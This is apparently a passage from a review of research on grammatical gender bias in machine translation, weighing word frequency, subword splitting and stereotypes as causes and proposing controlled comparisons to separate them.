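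The two results may be compatible. Lesci and colleagues measured how likely a model is to write a word, while a translation model also uses the source sentence. In German and Spanish, the model usually writes the article before the noun, and the masculine and feminine articles are both common words. Splitting the noun therefore can't directly make *la* less likely, although a system that compares several finished translations may still reject the one whose noun is split into more pieces. Splitting also can't explain the gains that Manna and colleagues found after instruction tuning, because TowerInstruct splits Italian words the same way TowerBase does.

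### Two kinds of frequency

The finding about frequency is hard to separate from association. In the German sample of Eluz and colleagues, masculine forms of the professions were almost ten times as frequent as feminine ones. If a model writes *Mechaniker* for a woman because it has seen that form far more often than *Mechanikerin*, it has learned a link between mechanics and men. Frequency is a separate explanation only when a word is rare in both genders, as with an obscure job title.

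Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, separated the effects of absolute and relative frequency on English verb agreement. They trained versions of the language model BERT from scratch, varying how often verb forms occurred in the training text, and tested whether the model chose *add* or *adds* to match the subject. Rare forms caused errors because the model hadn't learned whether they were singular or plural. When it had learned this, it generally applied the rule. Relative frequency caused errors in which the model chose the more common form even when the rule required the other. In grammatical but meaningless sentences, the error rate was 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent.

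If absolute rarity explains a model's gender errors, the model would not have learned that *-euse* is feminine, whereas if relative frequency explains them, it would have learned this but still write the masculine.

Conti and Wisniewski (2023), in *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, removed stereotypes altogether. They generated simple French sentences from rules, controlling how often each noun and each gender occurred, and trained small language models on them. A probe then predicted the gender of nouns it had not been trained on. When no nearby word showed the noun's gender, as in *chaque artiste* ("each artist"), the probe was right for 73.9% of the rarest nouns and 77.3% of the most frequent. Accuracy rose to about 98% for both groups when a nearby word did show it. In this artificial language, a clearly gendered article or adjective was enough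 for the probe to identify the gender of even rare nouns.

The balance of genders in the training data also did not determine the models' default gender. Conti and Wisniewski trained twenty models at each of several proportions, from 50% feminine phrases down to 10%, and looked at nouns whose gender the text never revealed. Some models favored the more common gender, others favored the rarer one, and some had a strong preference even when the genders were balanced. These were small models trained on a toy language, so the result shows only that a bias can arise without an imbalance.

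Natural data also count against the idea that systems simply follow word frequency. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied how a system that translates English speech into Spanish, French and Italian handles words that speakers use about themselves. They counted the masculine and feminine forms of each word in the system's training text. Between 85.5% and 92.1% of the feminine forms the system wrote were rarer there than their masculine counterparts.

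That alone doesn't rule out an effect of frequency, because the feminine is the rarer form of most words. In the published counts, the system chose the feminine in 53% of cases (58 of 109) when that form was more common in training, and in 42% (443 of 1,043) when the masculine was more common. A system that simply followed word frequency would have chosen the feminine in nearly 100% and nearly 0% of cases. The difference of 11 points may also reflect who was speaking.

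The researchers replaced the encoder's output with zeros to find out which gender the decoder prefers without the audio. The masculine then received an average share of probability of 0.74 to 0.81, higher than the masculine share of 0.68 to 0.71 in the training text. The decoder had apparently learned a general masculine preference, which the speaker's voice often overcame.

### How training may neglect the French cue

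The French–English researchers' account of training, outlined earlier, also doesn't depend on rare nouns or stereotypes. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. The gradient on that word's score has size 1 − p. If the English context alone gives *his* a probability of 0.9, a sentence about a man produces a gradient of only 0.1, and little of it reaches the encoder. If the correct word is *her* and its probability is 0.2, the gradient is 0.8.

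The larger adjustments for feminine sentences, described earlier, fit this account. Wisniewski and colleagues applied the training penalty mentioned at the start through a different loss, called softmax-margin:

loss = −z(correct) + log Σᵧ exp[z(y) + cost(y, correct)]

Here z(y) is the model's score for word y. When every cost is zero, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. A positive cost is added to a wrong word's score during training, so the correct word has to outscore it by a margin. Suppose *his* and *her* are the only words, both have a score of 2, and *her* is correct. The probability of *her* is 0.5, and the gradient that raises its score has size 0.5. With a cost of 1 on *his*, the probability used in training falls to 0.27 and the gradient grows to 0.73.

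The researchers penalized the use of *his* for *her*, *her* for *his*, and *its* for either. They set the penalty at 10% of the average score in the decoder's last layer, and other values worked no better.

| French subject | Accuracy with the new loss | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine article and noun | 35.3% | +2.2 |
| Feminine article, epicene noun | 35.1% | +3.2 |
| Masculine article and noun | 76.6% | +0.1 |
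| Masculine article, epicene noun | 84.5% | −0.2 |
| *L'* with a gendered noun | 39.2% | −1.2 |
| *L'* with an epicene noun | 41.1% | +0.7 |

The gains on feminine subjects amount to about 33 more correct translations out of 1,310. Wisniewski and colleagues take them as confirming that ordinary training fails to transfer gender fully from the source. The gains are in the direction their account predicts, but accuracy on *l'* with a gendered noun fell by 1.2 points, so a change of two or three points may be partly chance. Some of the gain could also come from the same change that lowered accuracy on *its*. A system that stopped treating *la cafetière* as a coffee maker would write *her* more often without having become better at identifying gender.

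### Controls that would separate the explanations

Rarity, splitting and stereotypes usually occur together. Texts rarely mention female mechanics, so the feminine noun is rare and is split into more pieces. To separate these causes, researchers would need comparisons that vary one and hold the others constant.

| Comparison | What stays equal | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The same noun whole and forced into pieces | frequency, stereotype | splitting |
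| Feminine nouns from male- and female-stereotyped jobs, matched in frequency and length | rarity, splitting | stereotype |
| Rare and common job titles with the same ratio of masculine to feminine forms | relative frequency | absolute frequency |
| Models trained on texts that differ only in how often a feminine form replaces the masculine | the noun's total frequency | relative frequency |

In the first comparison, the model might react to the unfamiliar pieces rather than to splitting itself, unless it was trained on varied splits of the same words. Models that read single characters avoid this problem. Libovický, Schmid and Fraser (2022), cited by Eluz and colleagues, found that character-level systems translating into Czech and German had about as much gender bias as subword systems.

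In the second comparison, researchers should measure both the gender the model chooses and how much the log-odds of the masculine form change when the pronoun switches from *he* to *she*. If stereotypes matter apart from rarity, the model should start closer to the masculine for mechanics than for equally rare female-stereotyped jobs. If rarity weakens the model's use of the pronoun, this change should be smaller for rare nouns, whether they are stereotyped as male or female.

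Both matched comparisons require counts from the model's own training text. Eluz and colleagues had only a sample of that text. Conti and colleagues chose older speech systems because all of the systems' training data came from a single public dataset, which is seldom true of newer models.
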